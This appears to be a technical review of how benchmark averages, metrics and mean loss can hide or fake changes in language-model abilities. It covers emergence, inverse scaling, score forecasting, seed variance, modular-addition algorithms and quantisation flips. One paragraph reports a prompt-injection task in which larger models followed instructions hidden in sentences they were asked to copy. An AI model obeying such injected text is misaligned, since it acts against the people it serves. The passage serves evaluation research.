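*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. It found that emergent abilities appeared mainly on multiple-choice tests and tests that require an exact string, according to the summary in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024).

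Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match metric gives credit only if all ten are right, so the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

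Halving the model's errors raises its score by about 10 points between the first two rows, and halving them again raises it by 24. A small test makes the start of the curve look even flatter. On a 100-question test, a model with a true score of 0.6% will score zero more than half the time, which hides its slight ability.

Counting the wrong tokens in an answer instead gives partial credit. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored addition problems this way, the models' digits gradually became more accurate as the number of parameters grew.

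Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that exact match could make small improvements look like emergence. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among models that still scored near chance. But they thought the metric was only part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string.

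Multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold. A model gets no credit when it gives the correct option a probability of 0.29 and a rival 0.30, and full credit when those numbers swap. This explains a jump on one question as model size increases. But on a test with thousands of questions, different questions would probably cross the threshold at different model sizes, so average accuracy would rise gradually. For the average to jump, many questions have to cross at about the same size, and the metric alone does not explain why they would.

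The p¹⁰ calculation also assumes that errors are independent. With a per-token accuracy of 0.80, a model could get every token right in 80% of answers and every token wrong in the rest, which would give an exact-match score of 80%. It could also make two errors in every ten-token answer and score zero.

### What a smoother metric can hide

A metric that gives partial credit is still an average, so it can change smoothly even when the underlying changes are abrupt, if they happen at different model sizes. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) makes much the same reply to the mirage argument, and concludes that only examining the network's internals can settle whether a capability is new.

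Suppose, for example, that as models get larger, they master the ten digits of a sum one at a time, and guess each remaining digit with a 10% chance of being right. Each newly mastered digit raises the average accuracy per digit by nine percentage points. The table compares these models with others whose accuracy is the same on every digit.

| Average accuracy per digit | Exact match, digits mastered one at a time | Exact match, all digits equally accurate |
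|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1% | 14% |
| 91% | 10% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both families have the same partial-credit curve. Plotting accuracy for each digit position would distinguish them, as it did for the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on five-digit sums.

Some jumps in performance remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. They used accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. All three improved sharply once the loss fell below a certain value, which is evidence against the claim that discontinuous metrics create every jump. But the smoother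 scores are averages over whole exams, so a turning point in the average may not appear on any particular question.

For some tasks there is reason to expect a threshold. Wei and colleagues suggested that the minimum number of layers a model needs might grow in proportion to the number of sequential steps in the problem. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes such a problem, a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A shallower network could not solve it, whichever metric was used. This refutes the idea that emergence is always an illusion, but it does not show that GPT-3's arithmetic improved for the same reason.

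*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sharp transitions but not others, because researchers have also seen them in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples. Random seeds make it harder to tell whether the metric explains a transition, because scores from different seeds can fall into two separate groups, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

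### Easy and hard questions that offset each other

A flat stretch before a jump can also hide movement in both directions. Wu and Lo tested 56 language models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. They scored each answer as

−(1 − p)²,

where p is the probability of the correct option as a share of the probability given to all the listed options. A perfect answer scores 0 and a confidently wrong one scores close to −1.

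As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then began a lasting rise. Below about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, the two trends roughly offset each other, so the overall score stagnated. It began to climb at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started to rise again.

The smoother metric removed the jump on a set of questions in Persian, but scores on MMLU and an arithmetic test still rose sharply, so it did not settle the dispute over emergence. Wu and Lo divided questions into three groups by difficulty and found opposing trends of varying strength on six multiple-choice tasks. They caution that other emergent tasks may not show the pattern clearly.

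Wu and Lo suggest that on the hard questions, small models learn to solve an easier problem that resembles the real one. For example, one MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave the correct option a lower probability than the one that would be right without the word "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest that mid-sized models overfit, or respond to accidental patterns in their training data, and that still larger models overcome this.

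The way they defined difficulty allows a less interesting explanation. They ranked each question by how well the models below the threshold had done on it, so the "easy" questions are those where these models gave the right answer a high probability, for whatever reason. A model that has learned nothing about the questions and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores −0.56 on every question. If it becomes more confident without learning anything, giving 0.7 to one arbitrary option and 0.1 to each of the others, it scores −0.09 on the quarter of questions where the arbitrary choice is right and −0.81 on the rest. If a researcher then sorts the questions by these scores, the "easy" ones have improved and the "hard" ones have got worse, although accuracy is still 25%.

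One of Wu and Lo's examples suggests that something like this happened. A question in the easiest group asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The correct option is the first, 90%, and small models gave it an average probability of 0.44. The other options received 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, in the order listed. The models may have known the history, but they may also have favoured options near the top of the list, or large numbers. Shuffling the options would test whether the models favoured those near the top, and ranking the questions by how often people get them wrong would avoid using the models to define difficulty. The flat average hides real changes on individual questions under either explanation, but those changes are a sign of developing ability only if Wu and Lo's explanation is right.

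They also used the groups to make forecasts. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU, this average predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. The test favoured their method, because they had picked the threshold by looking at the accuracy plot and chosen the flexibility of each curve to suit the shapes they had observed. The fit for easy questions also tended to be too high and the one for hard questions too low, so part of the forecast's accuracy came from errors that cancelled.

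### Tasks that get worse with size

Scores on some tasks fall as models grow, even while the mean loss on ordinary text improves. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The researchers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute, including private models that contestants could not have used to select their questions. Human workers agreed with at least 98% of the official answers on each winning task, so wrong answer keys do not explain the results.

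In Memo Trap, a model has to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. NeQA negates ordinary questions, for example by asking what a beagle is not. Small models answered roughly at random, but many model families fell below chance beyond about 10²² FLOPs. McKenzie and colleagues explain this in stages. A small model can answer neither the original question nor the negated one. A larger model can answer the original but overlooks the negation, so it becomes reliably wrong. An even larger model may handle the negation, and the score would then recover.

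Several tasks did reverse in this way when researchers tested PaLM. The Prompt Injection task, which asks a model to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, showed the opposite pattern. Loss fell up to about 10²¹ FLOPs as models learned to copy the sentence, then rose as they began to follow the inserted instructions. A forecast from the smaller models would have got the direction wrong.

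Accuracy can also exaggerate what has changed. On a logic task called Modus Tollens, accuracy in most model families fell from nearly 100% for small models to nearly 0% for large ones. But the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 100% without any reasoning. The fall may reflect only a change in the models' default answer. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored almost perfectly on this task but was still below chance on Memo Trap.

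The contest shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are, since contestants were looking for them. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) used ten of the winning tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA to test whether the same decline happens within a training run. The largest Pythia model got worse during training on eight of the twelve. On five, including Memo Trap, larger models' performance fell more as training went on. The paper's statistical tests overstate the certainty of this because they treat eight checkpoints from each of eight models as 64 independent observations, even though checkpoints from the same run resemble each other.

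The Resisting Correction task asks a model to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes. Among the Pythia models, only the one with 12 billion parameters got worse at it, and among the Anthropic models that McKenzie and colleagues followed through training, only the one with 52 billion parameters did. Testing only the smaller models in either family would have missed this decline.

### Forecasting scores from loss

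Developers want to know how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. Mean loss is fairly easy to forecast, so a common method is to predict the loss, then convert it into a score on each downstream task (a test of some ability other than predicting ordinary text). In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this conversion is regular by reexamining 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. That study had reported a nearly straight-line relation between loss and the logarithm of aggregate error.

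Only 18 of the 46 individual tasks (39%) closely followed a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into tasks that got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy, or jumped. An aggregate can therefore be predictable even when most of the tasks in it are not.

The text used to measure loss can also change how models compare. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on program code instead, the C4 models seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training data looked better. The models' answers stayed the same, so these changes came entirely from the measured loss.

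Loss can still be a useful guide. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the training data stays the same, even when model size, architecture and tokenizer change. The reversals that Lourie and colleagues found came from comparing models trained on different data.

### Forecasting accuracy directly

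In December 2025, a group at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion by leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute C with

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. They kept the number of training tokens at 20 per parameter.

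This simple law can produce a curve that looks like emergence. Suppose a model scores 10% above the guessing baseline on a benchmark's rescaled measure, and α = 0.3, so that ten times as much compute halves −ln Q.

| Compute, relative to that model | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 75% |

Results from only the first four models would show a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise, while results from only the last three would show steady improvement. In the exact-match example, if per-token accuracy follows the law and errors are independent, the score on a ten-token answer also follows it, with the same α and an A ten times as large. Requiring ten correct tokens therefore moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic compute axis without changing its shape.

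Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points. A more flexible formula with a bend in it had an average error of about 2.5 points, although each formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks. In a separate comparison, methods that first predicted loss and then converted it into a score had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for the law, which predicts scores directly. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that compound from one stage to the next.

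When fitting the law behind these forecasts, Krajewski and colleagues left out every model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were noisy. The law therefore describes how a score grows once it is clearly above chance, and gives little help in predicting when it will get there. After they recalculated its constants, the law also fitted well for a second set of models trained only on C4, at least on the eight benchmarks where accuracy rose more than 10 points above chance. However, those models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, so a forecast made for one mix of training data may fail for another.

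### Forecasting from the losses on single tokens

In January 2026, Hu, Lourie, Cho and two colleagues tested whether averaging the loss throws away useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), they trained a neural network to forecast the accuracy of language models. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped formula that converts mean loss into accuracy had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

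A version of the network that saw only the early scores achieved about 90% of this improvement, so the token losses contributed roughly 10%. Adding the mean loss to the early scores gave no overall benefit.

However, the 66-task average hides a difference between MMLU and the other benchmarks. The average appears to combine MMLU's 57 subjects with nine other benchmarks, since weighting the published errors that way reproduces both headline figures to within rounding. MMLU would then make up 86% of the average. The table shows the average error for each part in percentage points.

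| Method | MMLU | Nine other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Formula using mean loss | 3.57 | 3.56 |
| Network, early scores only | 2.11 | 2.12 |
| Network, early scores and mean loss | 2.08 | 2.85 |
| Network, early scores and token probabilities | 2.02 | 1.78 |

Token probabilities account for about 6% of the improvement over the formula on MMLU and about 19% on the other nine benchmarks. The models may have been too small to show much on MMLU. Always predicting the average MMLU score from the training set gave an error of 3.87 points, barely worse than the formula's.

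An ideal forecaster would ignore an unhelpful input, so the poor result with mean loss on the nine benchmarks must partly reflect how that version of the network learned. Comparing token probabilities with early scores alone is a better measure of what the token losses add, and it shows a modest advantage for token probabilities.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Lourie and colleagues found regularity in a minority of tasks, while the two later papers report errors of about 2 points. These results are compatible because the three papers differ in their tasks, measures of success and forecasts.

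The 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined included many from BIG-Bench, where jumps and reversals are common. The Apple group used twelve popular benchmarks on which larger models generally do better, and included none of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The format of a task can also affect how performance changes with scale. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in the data from Gadre and colleagues, but followed a clean trend in a second set of models tested with a different number of answer choices.

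Lourie and colleagues tested whether each task followed a particular curve, while the other two papers measured how far predictions were from the true scores. A small average error is easy to achieve on a task whose scores hardly change, even if they follow no trend, so the error needs to be compared with a baseline, such as always guessing the average score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the forecasting network's error was 5.3 points and the baseline's was 7.0. On HellaSwag, the corresponding errors were 0.5 and 6.6.

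Conclusions also depend on the range of models compared. BoolQ showed no apparent trend in the second set of models that Lourie and colleagues examined, which covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared over the wider range in the Gadre data. Krajewski and colleagues excluded models that scored near chance, which removes the flat stretch that makes a task look emergent. Hu and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by observing the first fifth of the run they were forecasting. This method can help researchers decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one.

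A direct comparison would apply all the methods to the 28 irregular tasks, use only smaller models to predict larger ones, and keep the models that score near chance. It would also report the error on each task alongside the error from guessing that task's average score, so a large group of similar or nearly flat tasks could not dominate the result.

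## Models with equal scores and different internals

When researchers compare models of different sizes, the score and the network change together, so it is hard to tell which internal differences go with which gains. A matched comparison instead uses networks with nearly the same headline score that differ in one known respect, such as the random seed, the architecture or the number of bits used to store each weight. The researcher then measures something the score leaves out, such as accuracy on an unusual test, the answers to individual questions or the activity of the hidden layers.

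Comparing the internals of two models with equal scores will almost always find some difference, because training runs with different seeds do not end with identical weights. The difference matters if it changes the network's behaviour on some input, or if the research question is about the mechanism itself.

### The same training with different seeds

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model on a dataset called MNLI. Each copy learned to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small output layer that picks the label.

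Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new MNLI examples. Any two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 were right or all 100 were wrong on 72% of the examples. Looking at individual examples is the usual remedy for a misleading average, but here it would have shown mostly agreement.

The copies' scores differed widely on HANS, a test built from sentences on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%. Across all the HANS examples where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best copies did poorly.

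HANS has six main categories, and scores on the other five were fairly consistent. If the categories count equally, a 50-point gap on one of them moves the overall HANS score by only about 8 points, so a researcher who reported just the overall score would have missed most of the variation.

Later work connected the behaviour that McCoy and colleagues measured to the models' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples lie in a separate basin of the loss landscape from those that failed. The loss stays low along a straight line between the weights of two copies in the same basin, but rises along a line between basins. A copy's basin therefore predicts a failure that its MNLI score does not.

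This situation is usually called underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified when several different solutions fit the data and score equally well on the test, so incidental choices such as the seed determine which one the network learns. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many equally good minima, and that reducing the variation may require models with stronger built-in assumptions about language.

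Some variation between seeds is only noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The error rates had standard deviations of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With unlimited test examples, these would be an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore accounted for about 7% of the smaller model's variance (the square of the standard deviation), compared with 86% of the larger model's. Choosing the seeds that scored best was nearly useless for the smaller model, since the top 15% of its runs on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on another. Noise of this size could not produce the 66-point range on HANS.

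### Outcomes with two peaks

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how scores are distributed across random seeds as models grow. At each size, they trained 200 small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. If half of the runs score 90% and the other half score 0%, the mean is 45%, even though no run scores near that.

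Most scaling studies train only one model per size, so chance can make a gradual improvement look sudden or uneven. Suppose the chance of success rises over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, and a 41% chance of seeing the curve fall at some point.

Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern in the addition networks. The most common score jumped at a particular width or depth, while the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. On a counting task, mean accuracy fell over some ranges of size, but the average among successful runs did not. The mean can therefore fall as networks get larger because fewer runs succeed, not because the successful ones perform worse.

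The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure. So the all-or-nothing scoring central to the dispute over emergent abilities did not produce them.

The high cluster, however, appeared suddenly, when the networks reached three layers in one series or two attention heads per layer in the other. Networks with one layer failed however wide they were. The skill thus had a real minimum size, but it was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, and a single run per size could easily have given the wrong minimum.

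Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and randomised its last attention layer and output layer. They then retrained it on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | MMLU accuracy across the 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
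| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All around or above 25% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not answer in the required format. The clusters therefore mainly separate copies that relearned the format from copies that did not, and following a format is a less interesting skill than the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. Repairing a damaged model also differs from training one from scratch, so this is only indirect evidence about jumps in large models. The result still shows clearly that mean loss can hide a split in MMLU scores, since the training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth peak.

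A third experiment trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "The dog that can bark will sleep" becomes "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" A network might instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, here "can", because the question examples in training fitted both rules. In one setting, three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. A mean of 70% would describe a typical three-layer network well. The six-layer networks would have the same mean if 70% of them had learned the correct rule and the rest the wrong one, even though no individual network would score close to 70%.

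### Clock and pizza

On HANS, the difference between networks showed up as wrong answers, but in modular addition, networks can answer every question correctly and still appear to use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that had learned addition modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always gave the two input numbers equal weight.

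Zhong and colleagues call Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric algorithm the "clock". It requires multiplying sines and cosines, which attention can do. Without adjustable attention, the second network used what they call the "pizza" algorithm:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as the clock algorithm does.
2. Take the midpoint between them. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre.
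3. Find which line the midpoint lies on. The lines divide the circle into slices, and finding the right slice requires only absolute values, which the network's ordinary hidden units can compute.

The two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when a and b are equal, but only 0.03 when k = 1 and the numbers are 29 apart, so the correct answer scores barely higher than the others. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. The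 pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the representations of the two input numbers. The responses should match in the pizza algorithm, because it begins by averaging the two representations. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, whose scores depend heavily on a − b. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

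This difference does not show up in accuracy, but it might show up in loss. Someone who suspected that a − b mattered could split the loss by its value and check whether the model is less confident on nearly opposite pairs. Thinking of that split is the hard part, since nothing about the task suggests that 1 + 30 should be harder than 15 + 16.

When Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention increased. This result covers only the networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers examined only briefly.

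Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there were two algorithms at all. They start from earlier evidence that each first-layer neuron's input is roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron that shares a frequency, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza algorithm's midpoint. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were usually close to equal, with either kind of attention. The researchers also downloaded a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in one such group of its neurons, and plotting those dimensions gave the same filled disc as in a pizza network. They conclude that the clock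 does not occur naturally in practice.

Clock and pizza networks still differ on the two earlier measures, and the dispute is over whether that difference amounts to a different algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats them as versions of one general procedure, despite their low-level differences. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates (about four apart for k = 15, because 59/15 is 3.93), and combining several groups leaves one. The networks are the same at that level of description, but a researcher who wants to predict which sums will get a network's least confident answers still needs to know how strongly its scores depend on a − b.

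### One picture, two networks

Networks that give the same output for every input can still be organised differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The activity of each hidden neuron can also be drawn as a picture.

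Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and software produced altered copies of the networks that generated them. They converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

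In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular for 12 layers and became symmetrical only at the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these weight changes to show, but they published the full set and reported similar results for random directions in weight space.

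No test question could separate these two networks. They differ visibly only when their weights are changed, as further training would do. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that disorganised internals could make a network worse at learning new things and at generalising from sparse data. The comparison does not show that gradient descent causes the disorganisation. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing networks whose altered copies looked interesting, which may have favoured weights with orderly effects. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that training towards a single fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

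Their evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong each time. The model may have used different mechanisms for different objects, or one unreliable mechanism for both, and a single pair of prompts is not enough to tell which.

### Answers that flip under compression

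Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run. One method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. They usually check the result by comparing its benchmark accuracy with the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, also counted *flips*, the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a share l of the answers is lost and a share g is gained, then

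change in accuracy = g − l,  flips = g + l.

If 7% of the answers go from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, most of the changes cancel out, so accuracy falls by only one percentage point even though 13% of the answers have flipped.

In tests of six quantisation methods on seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the method that kept weights at 8 bits and activations at 16 had negligible flips. Removing whole layers from a model also hardly changed accuracy, but flips rose steadily with each layer removed. Flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the MMLU count by a further 43%.

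The near balance between gains and losses is surprising, because a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer can be corrected only by changing to the one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. A small disturbance can reverse their order only if the gap is small, and gaps are smaller when the model is wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. One kind of 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

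Suppose such a model starts with 600 of 1,000 questions right. It then gets 30 of those wrong and changes its answers to 53 of the questions it had missed. If a third of those 53 answers become right, it gains 18, and accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If half become right, accuracy falls by about 0.4 points. Dutta and colleagues found that more than a third usually become right, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

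*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) turns this explanation into a formula. It counts any change in the model's top choice as a flip, whether or not the choice was right. If compression adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each option's score, then for small σ

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × σ / √π,

where ρ(0) is the density of near-ties, meaning how many predictions have almost no gap between the top two scores. If about 2% of the gaps are smaller than 0.1, ρ(0) is about 0.2, and noise of σ = 0.1 flips about 1.1% of the choices. Doubling the noise doubles the flips. Accuracy does not appear in the formula, so a model can have many flips without any loss of accuracy. Real compression is not quite random noise. For the same overall shift in the model's probabilities, random noise caused a median of 14% more flips than the compression methods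 did.

Dutta and colleagues accept that flips matter little to someone who cares only about the score on that benchmark. Flips matter more when a compressed model replaces one that people already use, because those people will get different answers. Dutta and colleagues also report that models with many flips did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, although this result depends partly on grades from GPT-4.

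A flip count also needs a baseline, because answers can change even when a model hasn't been compressed. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small decision-making models, Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those caused by restarting a model, switching the software that runs it or changing how inputs are batched.

Networks trained with different random seeds can also disagree. Hooker and colleagues had earlier dealt with this for image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), which compared a population of pruned networks, with some of their weights removed, to a population of unpruned ones. They flagged an image if the most common prediction differed between the two populations. This method works on new data without correct labels, and one odd training run cannot decide the result. But borderline images can still mislead. If 16 of 30 unpruned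 networks call an image a cat and 14 of 30 pruned ones do, with the rest calling it a dog, the method flags the image even though pruning has changed very little. Comparing two unpruned populations would show how often this happens by chance.

### Do internal profiles predict failures?

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, propose reporting measurements of a model's internals alongside its benchmark scores. They ran eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 prompts and calculated three numbers for each.

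The *uncertainty floor* is based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities. The researchers average the entropy over the prompts at each prompt length and take the lowest average. The other two numbers describe how the variation in the last layer's activity is spread over its K independent directions. If λ₁, …, λ_K are the variances along them, the *participation ratio* is

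(λ₁ + … + λ_K)² / (K × (λ₁² + … + λ_K²)),

and the *effective rank* is a similar measure based on the entropy of the variances. With four directions and variances of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the participation ratio is 0.40 and the effective rank is 0.44. Both would be 1 if the variances were equal and 0.25 if all the variation lay in one direction.

Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B performed similarly on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B had a much lower participation ratio and effective rank, which both describe the spread of a model's activity. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that the two models use distinct internal strategies. That inference goes beyond the data, because neither measure describes the computation that produces the activity.

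A profile would be more useful if it predicted a failure that the benchmarks miss. The researchers wrote two tests to check this, one on resolving ambiguous sentences and one on continuing patterns of symbols. Models with lower uncertainty floors did better on the first, and models with lower participation ratios did better on the second (both correlations were −0.79). But the researchers designed the tests to match the metrics, and the first has only 20 distinct items, each repeated five times. Its correlation with the uncertainty floor also ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 depending on the prompt lengths used.

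TruthfulQA is a fairer test because other researchers wrote it. The uncertainty floor had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy there, but larger models have lower uncertainty floors, and after controlling for size, the correlation shrank to −0.29 (p = 0.48). With eight models, this result does not rule out a real effect, but parameter count may predict TruthfulQA scores just as well as the profile does.

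McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT copies would remove the problem of size because they share an architecture. They also have nearly the same MNLI score, and their weights are public. The uncertainty floor does not apply directly to a model that outputs three labels, but the other two measures do. If either measure predicted which copies fail on HANS, it would add information that size and the headline score don't provide.

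Chakraborty and colleagues also suggest monitoring profiles in deployed models, where a rise in entropy might signal a problem before accuracy falls. This remains a proposal, and an operator would need to know how often such rises precede errors, because entropy also rises when the text is harder to predict.

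## Averages inside interpretability research

The internal profiles that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed reduce a model's activity on a hundred prompts to three numbers. Most research on mechanisms also relies on averages. A researcher may remove a component and report the mean change in the output, or test a circuit and report how much of the model's performance it reproduces on average. These averages can mislead in the same ways as mean loss, and also because the rest of the network may compensate for whatever the researcher removes.

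### Ablation and cancellation

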